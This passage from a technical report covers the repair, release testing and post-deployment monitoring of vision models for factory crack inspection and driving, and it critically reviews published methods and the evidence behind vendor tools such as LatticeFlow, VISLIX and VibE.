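In the first case, focal distillation cuts regressions by almost two-thirds and raises the error rate by only 0.2 points. But it also cuts the number of fixed images by two-thirds, because it keeps the new model close to the old one. When the training data doubled, it avoided regressions on 1.1% of images but lost corrections on 2.4%. This exchange is worthwhile for a plant only if a new failure costs more than twice as much as an old one.

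The margin-preserving method caused fewer regressions and made slightly more corrections. Its error rate across old and new classes was 32.8%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary training. A variant with marginally fewer regressions had an error rate of 34.1%. The method requires training an extra model, and its benefit may not carry over to repairs that add no classes.

In Yan and colleagues' first case, averaging 16 networks reduced regressions to 1.7% and the error rate to 26%, but running them takes 16 times as much computing. ELODI trains a single network to imitate such a group. In Ricci and colleagues' comparison, it regressed on 7.6% of images, more than their own method but less than ordinary training.

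*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews another approach, which keeps the old model running alongside the new one and chooses between their predictions for each image. The plant could reject a housing if either model predicts a crack. It would still catch every crack that the old model caught, but it would need twice the computing and would reject more good housings.

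### Controls for a convincing experiment

McNemar's test compares two particular models. It can support the decision to install one of them, but it cannot show that the repair method caused the improvement, because another training run might have ended differently. That takes further comparisons:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The old training data, trained again without the repair | a new training run fixes some errors by chance |
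| The same number of randomly chosen extra images | more data of any kind would have helped |
| At least three random starts for every version | one version was lucky |
| The same search for good settings for every version | the repaired model only had better settings |
| Slices that the repair did not target | the errors moved elsewhere |
| Sound models | the tool finds faults that do not exist |

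The HiBug2 experiments included the comparison with random images, while Apple's bicycle experiment used different training settings for the two repairs it compared.

The untouched slices should include those that earlier repairs targeted. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) warns that a new repair can undo a previous one, so a team may end up fixing the same faults repeatedly. The team should also repeat its tests with altered images, since a repair can shift a model's sensitivity from one factor to another. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an update can reduce robustness as well as accuracy. For instance, the new model may still recognise a crack but miss it after a tiny change to the image that did not affect the old model.

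Tests on sound models show how much harm a tool does when nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues, whose agent left all 21 sound models unchanged, also applied common general-purpose remedies to sound segmentation models. Recalculating the normalisation statistics, adapting the model to unlabelled images and fine-tuning all its weights lowered the mean IoU by 0.4 to 7 points. The team had specified these rival methods before any agent ran and had written down what it expected from each round, which made it harder to adjust the comparison afterwards. A tool that searches for error slices needs a similar test, such as reassigning the model's errors to images at random and running the search again. Any slices the tool then reports are false alarms.

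### A release rule

The team should write the release rule before it opens the locked test set. In the system of Renggli and colleagues, a rule can require, for example, that the new model be at least two points more accurate than the old one and change no more than 10% of the predictions. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the result is "unknown", and the team decides in advance whether that counts as a pass. The system handles only overall accuracy, but the same logic works for slices. For the housings, each group passes if the upper end of its Wilson interval is within the limit:

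| Group in the locked test set | Limit | Passes with at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cracked housings under glare | 5% missed | 7 missed |
| 1,000 cracked housings in normal light | 1% missed | 3 missed |
| 5,000 sound housings | 2% rejected | 80 rejected |

The full rule would have a row for every condition in the plant's table and would require an inspector to look at every crack that the old model found and the new one missed. If these cracks have something in common, they form a new error slice.

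A model that misses 5% of the cracks under glare has less than a 2% chance of passing the first row, but a good model with a true miss rate of 2% also fails it about a quarter of the time. Because a model has to pass every row, testing more slices blocks more good models without making it easier for a bad one to pass. A larger test set would reduce the number of good models rejected. Repeating the test until the model passes would make it easier for bad models to pass too.

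Suppose the repair lowers the miss rate under glare from 40% to 4% but raises it from 1% to 1.5% on all other housings. With five cracked housings a day under glare and 95 in other conditions, missed cracks fall from 2.95 to about 1.6 a day. The customer accepts two a day, but the new model exceeds the 1% limit for normal light. The developers should not decide whether to release it, because they have a stake in their repair succeeding. Renggli and colleagues give the test set and the requirements to a separate team. At the plant, the quality manager, who agreed the limits with the customer, makes the decision. The manager may relax the 1% limit, since it was only meant to keep missed cracks below two a day, but should record the reason and the new value.

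Sometimes the team can use both models instead of choosing one. If a filter detects 90% of the images with glare and rarely flags others, the station can send the flagged images to the new model and the rest to the old one. It would then miss about 1.3 cracks a day, fewer than with either model alone.

Such sums are harder to defend when the errors injure people. A pedestrian detector that improves by day and gets worse at night may prevent more accidents than it causes, but it shifts risk onto people who walk in the dark. The person responsible for the vehicle's safety has to decide whether to accept that shift, and a lower total does not by itself justify exceeding the night-time limit. Until a further repair brings night-time performance back within the limit, the manufacturer can keep the old model or restrict the new one to daylight.

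## Watching the deployed system and collecting new failures

After release, the model processes pictures that nobody has labelled. When the station passes a cracked housing, it records "sound", just as it does for a good one, and the plant may not learn of the mistake until a customer complains. The team therefore has to infer failures from the pictures, the model's predictions and whether those predictions are consistent with each other. The examples below use a larger line that makes 50,000 housings a day, about 500 of them cracked.

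### A change in the pictures and a loss of accuracy

A program that monitors only the pictures can raise false alarms and miss real failures. If the plant replaces its grey conveyor belt with a blue one, every picture changes and the program would raise an alarm, but a model that relies only on the metal stays just as accurate. If the customer lowers the limit on scratch length from 5 mm to 3 mm, the pictures look the same, so the program would miss the change even though the model now passes parts that the customer sends back.

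Xu lists three kinds of distribution shift, where x is a picture and y its correct answer:

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of pictures, P(x) | the right answer for a given picture, P(y given x) | blue belt |
| Label shift | the share of each class, P(y) | the look of each class, P(x given y) | a worn tool causes more cracks |
| Concept shift | the right answer for a given picture, P(y given x) | the mix of pictures, P(x) | stricter scratch limit |

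Label shift can do harm even if the model works as well as before. If the model misses 2% of cracks and a worn tool doubles the number of cracks, it will miss 20 a day instead of 10, although only one picture in a hundred looks different.

### Drift statistics

Drift monitoring compares the embeddings of recent pictures with those of reference pictures from a period when the system worked well. A common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones:

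MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the recent set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the similarity averages 0.8 within each set and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. To check whether chance could explain the result, the program mixes the pictures, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the groups differ at least as much as the original sets did.

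Xu applied MMD to driving pictures, after compressing each one to a short list of numbers. Samples of 1,000 daytime training pictures and 1,000 night pictures gave an average p-value of 0.03. After Xu added generated night scenes to the training data, the p-value rose to 0.15, which Xu takes as a sign that the two sets had become more alike. This is weak evidence, because an insensitive test can also produce a high p-value. The first result suggests that this test was insensitive, since a difference as obvious as the one between day and night should have given a p-value well below 0.03.

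With many pictures, a statistical test can flag a change that is harmless. Suppose average brightness rises from 0.500 to 0.502, while individual pictures vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 pictures from each period, the p-value is about 0.37. With 50,000 from each, it is far below one in a million, although the change is still harmless. The plant should therefore calculate the drift statistic for many pairs of normal days and raise an alarm only when a new value exceeds nearly all of them.

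Even then, the alarm does not show whether accuracy has fallen. *Suitability Filter* (2025) reviews methods meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones and notes that they need correct labels or several models.

### Objects that vanish for one frame

If a detector finds a car in the first and third frames of a video but not in the second, it probably missed the car in the second, since a car does not disappear for a tenth of a second. Similarly, if the left camera of a stereo pair shows a car, the right camera should usually show it too, because the two cameras are close together.

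Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, turned this idea into what they believed was the first complete system for finding a driving detector's errors without labels. It looks only for missed objects, because test drivers notice false alarms when the car brakes for nothing. It works as follows:

1. **Propose.** A tracking program follows each detected car into the next frame. For stereo pictures, another program calculates how far each object shifts between the two views and moves the boxes accordingly. Any moved box that matches no detection at an IoU of 0.5 is a candidate for a missed car.
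2. **Filter.** A classifier judges each candidate from 11 or 12 measurements, such as its position, its size and its overlap with other boxes. This removes many cases in which the tracker itself went wrong.

The team trained the detectors, the tracker and the classifier on scenes from a computer game and tested the system on real KITTI videos. The table gives the system's average precision in identifying missed cars among the candidates.

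| Cue | Detector | All candidates flagged | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Video | Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Video | RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Stereo | SSD | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Stereo | Faster R-CNN | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Stereo | RRC | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The video and stereo cues complement each other. For RRC, the system flagged 1,335 errors from video and 1,509 from stereo, but only 493 from both. The team also mapped the flagged errors from drives through Oxford and found several junctions with about twice the error rate of similar junctions nearby.

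These scores cover only the candidates. If a detector misses a car in every frame and both views, the car never becomes a candidate and the miss is not counted. Adding the cars the system found to RRC's detections raised the F1 from 84.0% to 87.5%, so many errors probably remained.

A factory station that turns each part in front of a camera can use the same check. If the model marks a scratch at steps 6 and 8 of the rotation but not at step 7, it probably either missed the scratch at step 7 or marked a reflection as a scratch at steps 6 and 8.

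### Model assertions

Programmers have long used assertions, short checks that report when a program reaches a state that should be impossible. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) applies them to model output. A model assertion is a small function that takes the model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means it found nothing wrong. None of the paper's assertions needed more than 60 lines of code.

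To measure precision, the team checked 50 random cases flagged by each assertion:

| Assertion | Reports an error when | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | an object vanishes and quickly returns | 96% |
| Appear | an object has no counterpart in nearby frames | 88% |
| Multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | the camera model and the LIDAR (laser scanner) model disagree | 98% |

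With 50 cases, the Wilson interval for the 88% runs from 76% to 94%. The study did not measure how many errors the assertions missed. Some of the errors they found had higher confidence than 94% of all boxes, so a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed them.

Labelling the flagged pictures and retraining on them can also improve the model. After each round, the team's selection program counts how often each assertion still reports an error. It then takes more pictures from the assertions whose counts fell most, and spreads a quarter of the labelling budget evenly across all assertions. On video of a street at night, a detector trained this way reached an mAP of 62% with 40% fewer labels than when pictures were chosen at random or for lowest confidence.

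In another experiment, when a car's box vanished from a frame, a program filled it in from the neighbouring frames to create the missing label. Training on 1,000 frames, 750 of them flagged for flicker, raised mAP from 34.4% to 49.9% without any human labels. The original detector had learned only from COCO photographs, so part of the gain may come simply from training on images from this camera.

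### Learning what is plausible

Hand-written rules need limits, such as the highest believable speed of a truck, and their severity scores are hard to compare. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, derive the limits from existing labels. Their system, Fixy, joins the boxes of one object into a track and learns how common each volume and speed is for each class. It scores a track by the average logarithm of these likelihoods:

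score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model detects a truck in two successive frames. The volumes of its two boxes have likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed has a likelihood of 0.21. The score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17. If the speed were nearly impossible, with a likelihood of 0.001, the score would fall to −2.95. Dividing by the number of likelihoods makes the scores of short and long tracks comparable.

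The meaning of a score depends on what the user is looking for. In label auditing, a plausible track without a human label probably shows an object that the labellers missed. To find the model's mistakes, Fixy replaces each likelihood p with 1 − p, so that implausible tracks rank first. In the example, the impossible speed then raises the score only from −0.40 to −0.32, so a track ranks high mainly if it is odd in several ways.

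| Error sought | Data | Precision of Fixy's top 10 | Precision of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects without any label | Lyft driving data | 69% | 32% to 39%, hand-written assertion |
| Objects without any label | Toyota Research Institute's data | 76% | 49% to 71%, hand-written assertion |
| Wrong model predictions | Lyft driving data | 82% | 42%, predictions of doubtful confidence |

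For the last row, the team first removed every error that three hand-written assertions could find, so Fixy's 82%, which comes from only five scenes, consists of additional errors. Some were boxes with the wrong class or position that persisted over many frames without flickering, and the model's confidence in them reached 95%. Fixy also found one missing label in an otherwise labelled track, and a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that an expert audit had missed. In one 15-second scene that people searched completely, 18 of the 24 unlabelled objects were in Fixy's top ten for their class.

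This approach handles rare objects poorly. An unusually long truck has an implausible volume even if the model detects it perfectly, so a person should check the ranking before anyone deletes a box.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate the accuracy itself. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence (ATC), starts with labelled pictures. If the model is right on 97% of them, ATC finds the confidence value that 97% of the model's answers exceed. If only 93% of answers exceed this value in the following month, ATC estimates the accuracy at 93%.

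Another method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the labelled pictures that resemble current ones. The earlier estimate of 79% accuracy for a camera that takes half its pictures in the dark used the same reasoning. It holds only if night pictures in use are no harder than those in the test set. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the mix of pictures changes but the right answer for each picture does not. A stricter scratch limit breaks this assumption. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) adds that any estimate made without labels requires some assumption.

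In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of estimating accuracy with 1,444 models on 29 datasets, all but two of them image collections. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracy. The table shows ATC and two other strong methods, Agreement and COTT. Agreement is based on how often different models give the same answer, and COTT compares the mix of predicted classes with the mix in the labelled data.

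| Test data | Change from training | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 of 10 |
| iWildCam | camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 of 10 |
| TerraInc | camera locations | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | only the worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 of 10 |
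| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | only the worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 of 10 |

A negative value means that the method tended to rate the worse models higher. Yu and colleagues suspect that the methods fail on the worst groups because the models are overconfident. For example, a model that has learned to link blond hair with women makes wrong predictions about blond men with high confidence. When they divided another dataset into groups without such shortcuts, the methods worked again. The estimates are therefore least reliable for error slices caused by shortcuts.

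Highly correlated estimates can still be inaccurate, because a method that scores every model 20 points too high still ranks them perfectly. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) measures the size of the error. Estimates from its better method are mostly within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, which is far too coarse for a plant with a 1% limit.

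*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's mAP using the overlapping candidate boxes that most detectors discard before producing their final output. If a final box and the discarded boxes around it all have high confidence, the detection is probably right. If a final box has low confidence and lies in the same place as its discarded neighbours, the detector is probably repeatedly predicting an object where there is none. A linear formula converts these two signals into the mAP estimate.

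Yoo and colleagues fitted the formula on altered pictures from all but one dataset and tested it on unaltered pictures from the remaining one. The root-mean-square error was 4.6 mAP points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 6.9 and 6.0 for the next best methods. Such an estimate can reveal a collapse in mAP, but a two-point loss would be too small to distinguish from the estimate's error.

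According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), most methods for estimating accuracy rely only on evidence from the model being evaluated, whose output becomes unreliable when the data shifts. The paper adds evidence from a large general-purpose model, though this may help less with an unusual product.

### Designing an alarm for the line

No single check is reliable enough, so the plant combines several and has people review what they flag. The first decision is how many reviews it can afford. At a flag rate of 0.5%, 50,000 housings a day produce 250 reviews, which take about 83 minutes at 20 seconds each. At 2%, there would be 1,000 reviews, or more than five and a half hours of work. The plant might divide the 250 like this:

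| Reason for review | Housings a day |
|---|---|
| Faint sign of a crack from one angle only | 80 |
| Two cameras disagree | 40 |
| Output breaks a rule, such as an impossible size | 30 |
| Picture unlike the reference pictures | 50 |
| Random choice among accepted housings | 50 |

The team sets each threshold by running the check on a few weeks of normal production and picking the value that flags the planned number of items for review. Adding a check requires either reducing the number of reviews for the other checks or finding more inspectors.

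Most flags will be false alarms. Suppose the model misses 10 cracks a day and the four checks flag 200 housings, which contain 6 of those cracks. The precision is 3%, which is 150 times better than random choice, which would find one missed crack in every 5,000 housings. Finding each missed crack takes about 33 reviews, or 11 minutes. If the plant holds flagged housings until someone has reviewed them, it also stops these six from reaching the customer.

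The random reviews can reveal kinds of failure that no check was designed to catch, but they cannot measure the miss rate. Even if 30 days of reviews turned up no missed cracks in 1,500 housings, the model could still be missing about 100 a day. To measure the rate, the plant can run 20 different housings with known cracks through the station every day. If the model misses none in 15 days, those 300 housings are enough to support a 1% limit on the miss rate. The housings should come from recent production, since old ones may not have new kinds of crack.

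An unusual rise in the number of flags can indicate a problem. If the checks normally flag 200 housings a day and the flags are independent, chance will push the count above 245 only about once in a thousand days. In practice flags come in bursts, so the plant should base its alarm limit on its own records. When dust on a lens suddenly causes 3,000 flags, someone should clean the camera, and reviewers should take a random sample of the flagged housings so that they don't see only pictures from the first hour.

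For every flagged housing and every random one, the system should log:

- all its pictures, including those from neighbouring angles
- the model's answers and confidence values, with the version of the model
- the time, serial number, batch, camera and exposure settings
- the check that flagged it and the score it gave

*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes similar data-collection software for cars. It tests written conditions against the car's live signals and can store the time, the context and the signals involved.

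Reviewers should judge each housing before seeing the model's answer. The team then divides the confirmed failures among the diagnosis, repair and locked test sets in the usual way. It keeps the randomly sampled housings separate from the flagged ones, because an error rate measured on flagged housings would be far too high.

After a month, the reviewers might have found 180 missed cracks, 40 of them under the bluish coolant film that nobody had listed as a condition. If only 5% of housings have the film, the team should add it to the table of conditions and properly measure the model's error rate on those housings. Retraining follows the same rules as any other repair. No automatic check would have detected the customer's new scratch limit, so every change to the quality rules should also prompt a new test of the model.

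### How fleets collect rare cases

A car fleet produces far more data than anyone can store or label. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), from the research centre FZI in Karlsruhe, describes three kinds of trigger used in the vehicle to select what to keep. A rule-based trigger responds to a signal, such as sudden braking. A semantic trigger responds to content, such as a picture that matches the words "animal on the road". An error-based trigger responds to a difference between expected and observed behaviour. One example is shadow mode, in which new software runs in the car without controlling it, and the car records scenes where the software would have acted differently from the driver.

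Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, reports figures for its own search. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, looked for rare situations in a recent set of driving logs:

1. Existing software had already labelled the logs with objects, tracks, map data and predicted movements. Rules searched these labels for situations such as a cyclist losing control, a pedestrian crossing in poor visibility or debris in the lane.
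2. Google's Gemini model searched for particular rare objects that the rules might not cover.
3. People reviewed the results and kept 30% of them.

The automatic search reduced 6,391,012 miles to 6,888, or 0.1%, and the human review reduced this further to about 0.03%. Waymo used such searches to build a public dataset of 4,021 driving scenes. Labellers marked when each critical event became visible and rated three possible paths for the car on a scale from 0 to 10.

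The 30% figure measures precision. The paper does not report how many rare situations remained in the other 99.9% of the miles, so their true frequency may be higher than 0.03%. Rules that search automatic labels also cannot find objects that the labelling software missed, which is one reason to add a search by a different model. AIDE searches a company's image pool in a similar way, but it can find only what the fleet has kept.

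According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo also uses a separate "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous trips, then turns these cases into simulated scenes for further training.

A fixed trigger, such as one for glare, keeps storing pictures of the same condition even after it has collected thousands. This happens on inspection lines as well as in vehicles. Reis and colleagues propose that the vehicle keep a running summary of the dataset and compare it with a target. If the target is 1,000 scenes of cyclists at night and the dataset has 990, another one adds little, but a cyclist in snow may be worth keeping if the dataset has only 20 such scenes. They present this as a design and leave tests in real vehicles to future work. A plant can apply a simple version today by capping the number of pictures it keeps for each condition and using the saved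 review time for conditions it has seen less often.

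## How companies use these tools and what the evidence shows

A team can assemble checks for labels, slices and repairs from open-source packages, or buy a single platform that combines them with an interface for browsing the results. Large firms have also built their own platforms. Suppliers mostly describe their products' features and the time they save, so buyers have to look elsewhere for evidence that the products reduce errors.

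### LatticeFlow

LatticeFlow is a spin-off from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, founded by the professors Andreas Krause and Martin Vechev, with Petar Tsankov as chief executive and Pavol Bielik as chief technology officer. It raised $12 million in October 2022, bringing its total funding to $14.8 million, according to AIwire's *LatticeFlow Secures $12M to Eliminate AI Data and Model Blind Spots* (2022). The announcement lists four customers, but includes no measured results for any of them: the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the younger AI companies Intenseye, Voxel AI and Carscan. It says the platform finds wrong labels, poor images and biases in datasets of millions of images, searches for "blind spots" (error slices) and repairs the model by altering training images.

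People who photograph a damaged car often point at the scratch, so a model trained on their pictures can learn to treat a finger as a sign of damage. In one example, LatticeFlow removed the fingers from all the training images. This removes the shortcut from the training data, but customers will still point at scratches, and the retrained model was trained on no images of fingers. Testing it on photographs of fingers on undamaged doors would show whether the repair worked.

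Bielik presented the search for blind spots in a 2023 talk. In announcing "intelligent workflows" for this purpose, LatticeFlow promises that engineers will find systematic failures earlier and with less manual work. It doesn't explain how the search forms its slices or how often they turn out to be real, so a buyer can't compare the search with published methods such as Domino or HiBug2.

In August 2023 the company described three years of work with the US Army (LatticeFlow, 2023). It reported that it had analysed a leading aeroplane detector and found that a plane's direction made no difference, that changes in lighting made the detector unstable, and that performance dropped to 75% over cities. The release does not name the measure or give the figure for other surroundings. It also reports a demonstration with a simple autonomous vehicle in which each model lost only a little accuracy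 under disturbance, but the system as a whole got 150 times worse. Small losses can add up when several models feed one controller, but the ratio is hard to interpret without the original failure rate. A 150-fold increase would raise a failure rate of 0.001% of runs to 0.15%, and a rate of 0.1% to 15%.

The most detailed customer story from LatticeFlow (now LatticeFlow AI) is about Athena AI, an Australian defence company that needed to detect small vehicles in drone footage and tell civilian ones from military ones. LatticeFlow reports that Athena cut its training data by 75% without losing performance, trained four times faster and saved up to 544 hours a quarter on data selection and quality checks.

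Training on a quarter of the images takes about a quarter of the time, so the faster training isn't a separate benefit from the smaller dataset. The 544 hours correspond to roughly one full-time job. Neither figure measures reliability. The story says the software helped prevent confusion between civilian and military vehicles, but gives no error rate before or after. It also doesn't say whether performance held up in rare conditions, which a 75% cut could remove from the training data without changing average performance.

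Some evidence that Athena uses LatticeFlow comes from outside LatticeFlow's own publications. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, an executive responsible for Athena's products says the company uses LatticeFlow for model testing. Defense Advancement reports that SightLine Applications, an American video-processing firm, had acquired Athena by then. The interview includes no measurement of the software's effect.

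In 2026 LatticeFlow turned to a different market. Its new platform, launched in July, manages the risks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The platform includes AI Atlas, a public registry that links more than 40 sets of rules, including the EU AI Act, to technical tests. The named customers are now the software company SAP, the energy company Axpo and Unique AI, which serves the financial industry, according to Help Net Security's *LatticeFlow AI connects governance frameworks with continuous AI risk monitoring*. In September the company added a service in which its own staff run risk assessments for customers, according to Help Net Security's *LatticeFlow AI offers managed risk assessments for enterprise AI systems*. Neither announcement mentions image recognition.

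LatticeFlow AI still offered its vision product in March 2026, when its page *Powerful Analysis. Made Simple* listed tools for data quality and blind spots. The page also advertised "95% cost reduction" three times in a row without specifying which cost, and had a heading about speech recognition above a paragraph about vision. The figure looks like leftover template text, and a buyer should ignore it.

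### VISLIX and the driving engineers

*VISLIX* (2025) came out of work at Bosch's North American research centre. The tool collects a detector's false alarms and missed objects and turns each one, together with its surroundings, into an embedding. It treats dense groups of embeddings as slices. A VLM answers questions about each error, such as what hides the object, and GPT condenses the answers into an explanation of the slice. Engineers see the slices on a map and can outline any area to create their own slice, or type a description such as "car in the snow".

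Six engineers and researchers from the driver-assistance industry tried the tool. None had worked on it, and they averaged almost seven years of experience. Each had a ten-minute introduction and then 30 minutes to examine detectors for two kinds of object, trained on PASCAL, a public collection of everyday photographs. They found plausible weaknesses, such as motorcycles mistaken for cars, and several noticed faulty labels. One participant spotted a dense area containing people with horses that the tool had not marked as a slice. The person detector's precision there was only 0.32.

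Another participant searched for cars in snow and got a slice with 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. Its precision was 0.38 and its recall 0.27, which implies three correct detections. The detector's recall for all cars was 0.78. The search covers only explanations of errors, so it probably left out snowy pictures on which the detector made no mistake, which would make snow look like a more serious weakness than it is. Johnson and colleagues suspected the same kind of selection in the slices that misled their students.

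The team then repaired the person detector, using eight slices that three of the participants had saved. The team looked for training images that resembled these slices, either by comparing embeddings or by matching the slice's written description. They trained the detector for one more pass on each selection and, as a control, on the original training images.

| Person detector | mAP |
|---|---|
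| Before the repair | 0.754 |
| Extra pass on the original images | 0.727 |
| Extra pass on images chosen by embedding | 0.788 |
| Extra pass on images chosen by description | 0.785 |

Extra training alone does not explain the gain, because the control, an extra pass on the original images, made the detector worse. For the same reason, the 3-point improvement over the starting model is a fairer measure than the 6-point lead over the control. A random selection of the same size would have been a better comparison. The team also seems to have measured the gain on the same validation images in which the participants had found the slices, which favours the targeted versions.

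The participants praised VISLIX as easy to use, but two found its explanations superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. VISLIX attributed a group of the dog detector's false alarms to towels and pillows, although the more likely reason was that the boxes covered only part of a dog. It also misinterpreted tiny detections, and attributed one group of errors to the detector mistaking wigs and reflective surfaces for chairs.

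### VibE and the habits of engineers

*VibE* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a study at Apple, began with interviews with seven engineers who develop vision models. The engineers seldom tested a suspected cause before acting on it, and usually just changed the model or the data and checked whether the score improved. One engineer investigating a food detector's poor results on burgers found other dishes in the background of every picture it did poorly on, but couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread or neither caused the problem. Another spent one to two hours manually picking out faces with a particular feature. Engineers often needed such collections to justify a large request to the teams that gather and label data.

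VibE speeds up this search. It groups pictures by their CLIP embeddings, and GPT-4 summarises each group and suggests how the worst pictures differ from the best. An engineer can then search the whole dataset for pictures that show a suspected cause and compare their average score (with a 95% confidence interval) to the average for all pictures. To protect private images, a model on the company's own computers captions each picture, and only the captions go to GPT-4.

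Six engineers from a major technology company, presumably Apple, used the tool for 15 to 20 minutes each on public data. Two of them examined an object detector on COCO. One divided the pictures into 50 groups and opened the group with the worst box placement, which mostly showed fruit on market stalls. The fruit was labelled inconsistently, with some boxes around a single banana and others around a whole pile. A search for "fruit in market" matched 77 of the group's 109 pictures. The rest of the group was no worse than average, so the engineer concluded that the fruit labels explained the low score. Penquitt and colleagues later documented the same inconsistency in COCO on a much larger scale.

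An engineer working on a model that reconstructs faces looked at the group of images on which it did worst. The group seemed to show people with headscarves and glasses, but most of the pictures were of the same woman. To check whether the problem extended beyond her, the engineer searched the whole dataset for headscarves and hats, and the model did worse on those images too.

VibE's confidence intervals need some caution, because the engineers picked the worst groups first, and some groups look bad by chance.

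Five of the six engineers formed hypotheses from the automatic summaries, and all six said the tool was valuable. Nobody measured how many of their conclusions were correct or how long they would have needed without the tool. If the participants were colleagues of the developers, they may also have judged it more favorably than outsiders would. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger, quantitative study is needed. The trials of VISLIX and VibE observed twelve people in total, each for no more than half an hour. Four of the VibE engineers later also used the tool on their own data and gave further feedback.

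### Voxel51, Cleanlab and Superb AI

Voxel51 makes FiftyOne, software for browsing image datasets and model results. It has no connection with Voxel AI, LatticeFlow's customer. *Introducing FiftyOne Enterprise Workflows to Accelerate Visual AI Innovation* (Moore, 2025) describes the paid version, which finds exact and near duplicates, blurred pictures and images with unusual brightness, shape or entropy. It can also show the results of two model versions side by side. Moore mentions no test of whether a difference between the versions could be due to chance, so a team should add McNemar's test itself. Voxel51 raised $30 million in its Series B round and was still publishing under its own name in October 2026. It announced that version 3.0 of its product adds a record of where data came from.

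Cleanlab, the company behind the confident-learning package and ObjectLab, has not operated independently since the recruitment network Handshake bought it in January 2026. Northcutt (2026) tells users in *Letter from the CEO* that the package will remain open source under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence, while the team concentrates on data for training the most advanced AI models. A plant can therefore keep using the package, but it should not count on new features for inspection images. The letter also shows why suppliers' figures need checking, since it claims more than 100 users among the Fortune 100, while the company description below it says Fortune 500.

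The South Korean company Superb AI sells a platform that lets people without programming skills build, run and monitor vision models. It reports total funding of 63 billion won (about $43 million), and its investors include Hyundai Motor and Samsung Electronics. In July 2026 it passed the technology evaluation for a listing on KOSDAQ, a South Korean stock market, and began preparing its application (이나연, 2026, *슈퍼브에이아이, 코스닥 기술성 평가 통과…상장예심 나선다*, ZDNet Korea). The company is expanding into training data for robots and self-driving cars.

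### How strong the evidence is

A buyer wants to know whether a tool will reduce the errors of a system in use. Judged by that question, the kinds of evidence rank as follows, strongest first:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured field outcome | fewer errors in use | other changes may have happened at the same time | none for the tools in this section |
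| Controlled benchmark | share of known faults found or repaired | planted faults can be easier than natural ones | AutoVDC, GH-ESD |
| User study | what people conclude with the tool | few people, short sessions | *VISLIX*, Yuan and colleagues |
| Company case study | a customer uses the product | the supplier selects the story and the figures | LatticeFlow AI on Athena |

A careful user study can be stronger evidence than a poor benchmark. Johnson and colleagues tested their students' hypotheses on new images and found that many convincing ones were wrong. The trials of VISLIX and VibE recorded what engineers thought and did, but did not include a comparable test.

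The examples that come closest to measuring results in the field do not show how much a diagnosis tool contributed. At the steel plant that Andrew Ng described, a person noticed the inconsistent labels, and the account comes from the supplier. Woven measured its drop in front collisions in its own evaluation, not on the road. Bosch's needle station rejected far fewer good parts after engineers added rules to the system without changing the models.

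The evidence has similar gaps in other industries. In rail, LatticeFlow names Siemens Mobility as a customer but reports no results, and Gannamaneni and colleagues measured a railway model's weaknesses but not the benefit of repairing them. In medical imaging, Domino found planted weaknesses in chest X-ray models, but this does not show that a hospital using it would miss fewer diseases.

Field results are hard to produce partly because they require so many cases. Suppose a repair cuts the miss rate for cracks from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of confirming this with separate samples, a plant needs about 2,300 housings with known cracks for each model. At 20 housings a day, that takes almost four months per model. The plant needs fewer housings if it tests both models on the same ones. It must also keep the lamps, cameras and quality rules unchanged during the trial, or record every change.

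### A test before buying

A buyer can get better evidence than a customer story in a few weeks by testing the platform on its own data. Someone who will not operate the tool plants faults in a copy of the data and tells neither the operators nor the supplier what they are. For the housings, these could be:

- 100 wrong labels, half on obvious cracks and half on faint ones
- copies of some training pictures in the test set
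- a model trained without any oily housings under glare
- a model trained on data in which most cracked housings lie on dark trays
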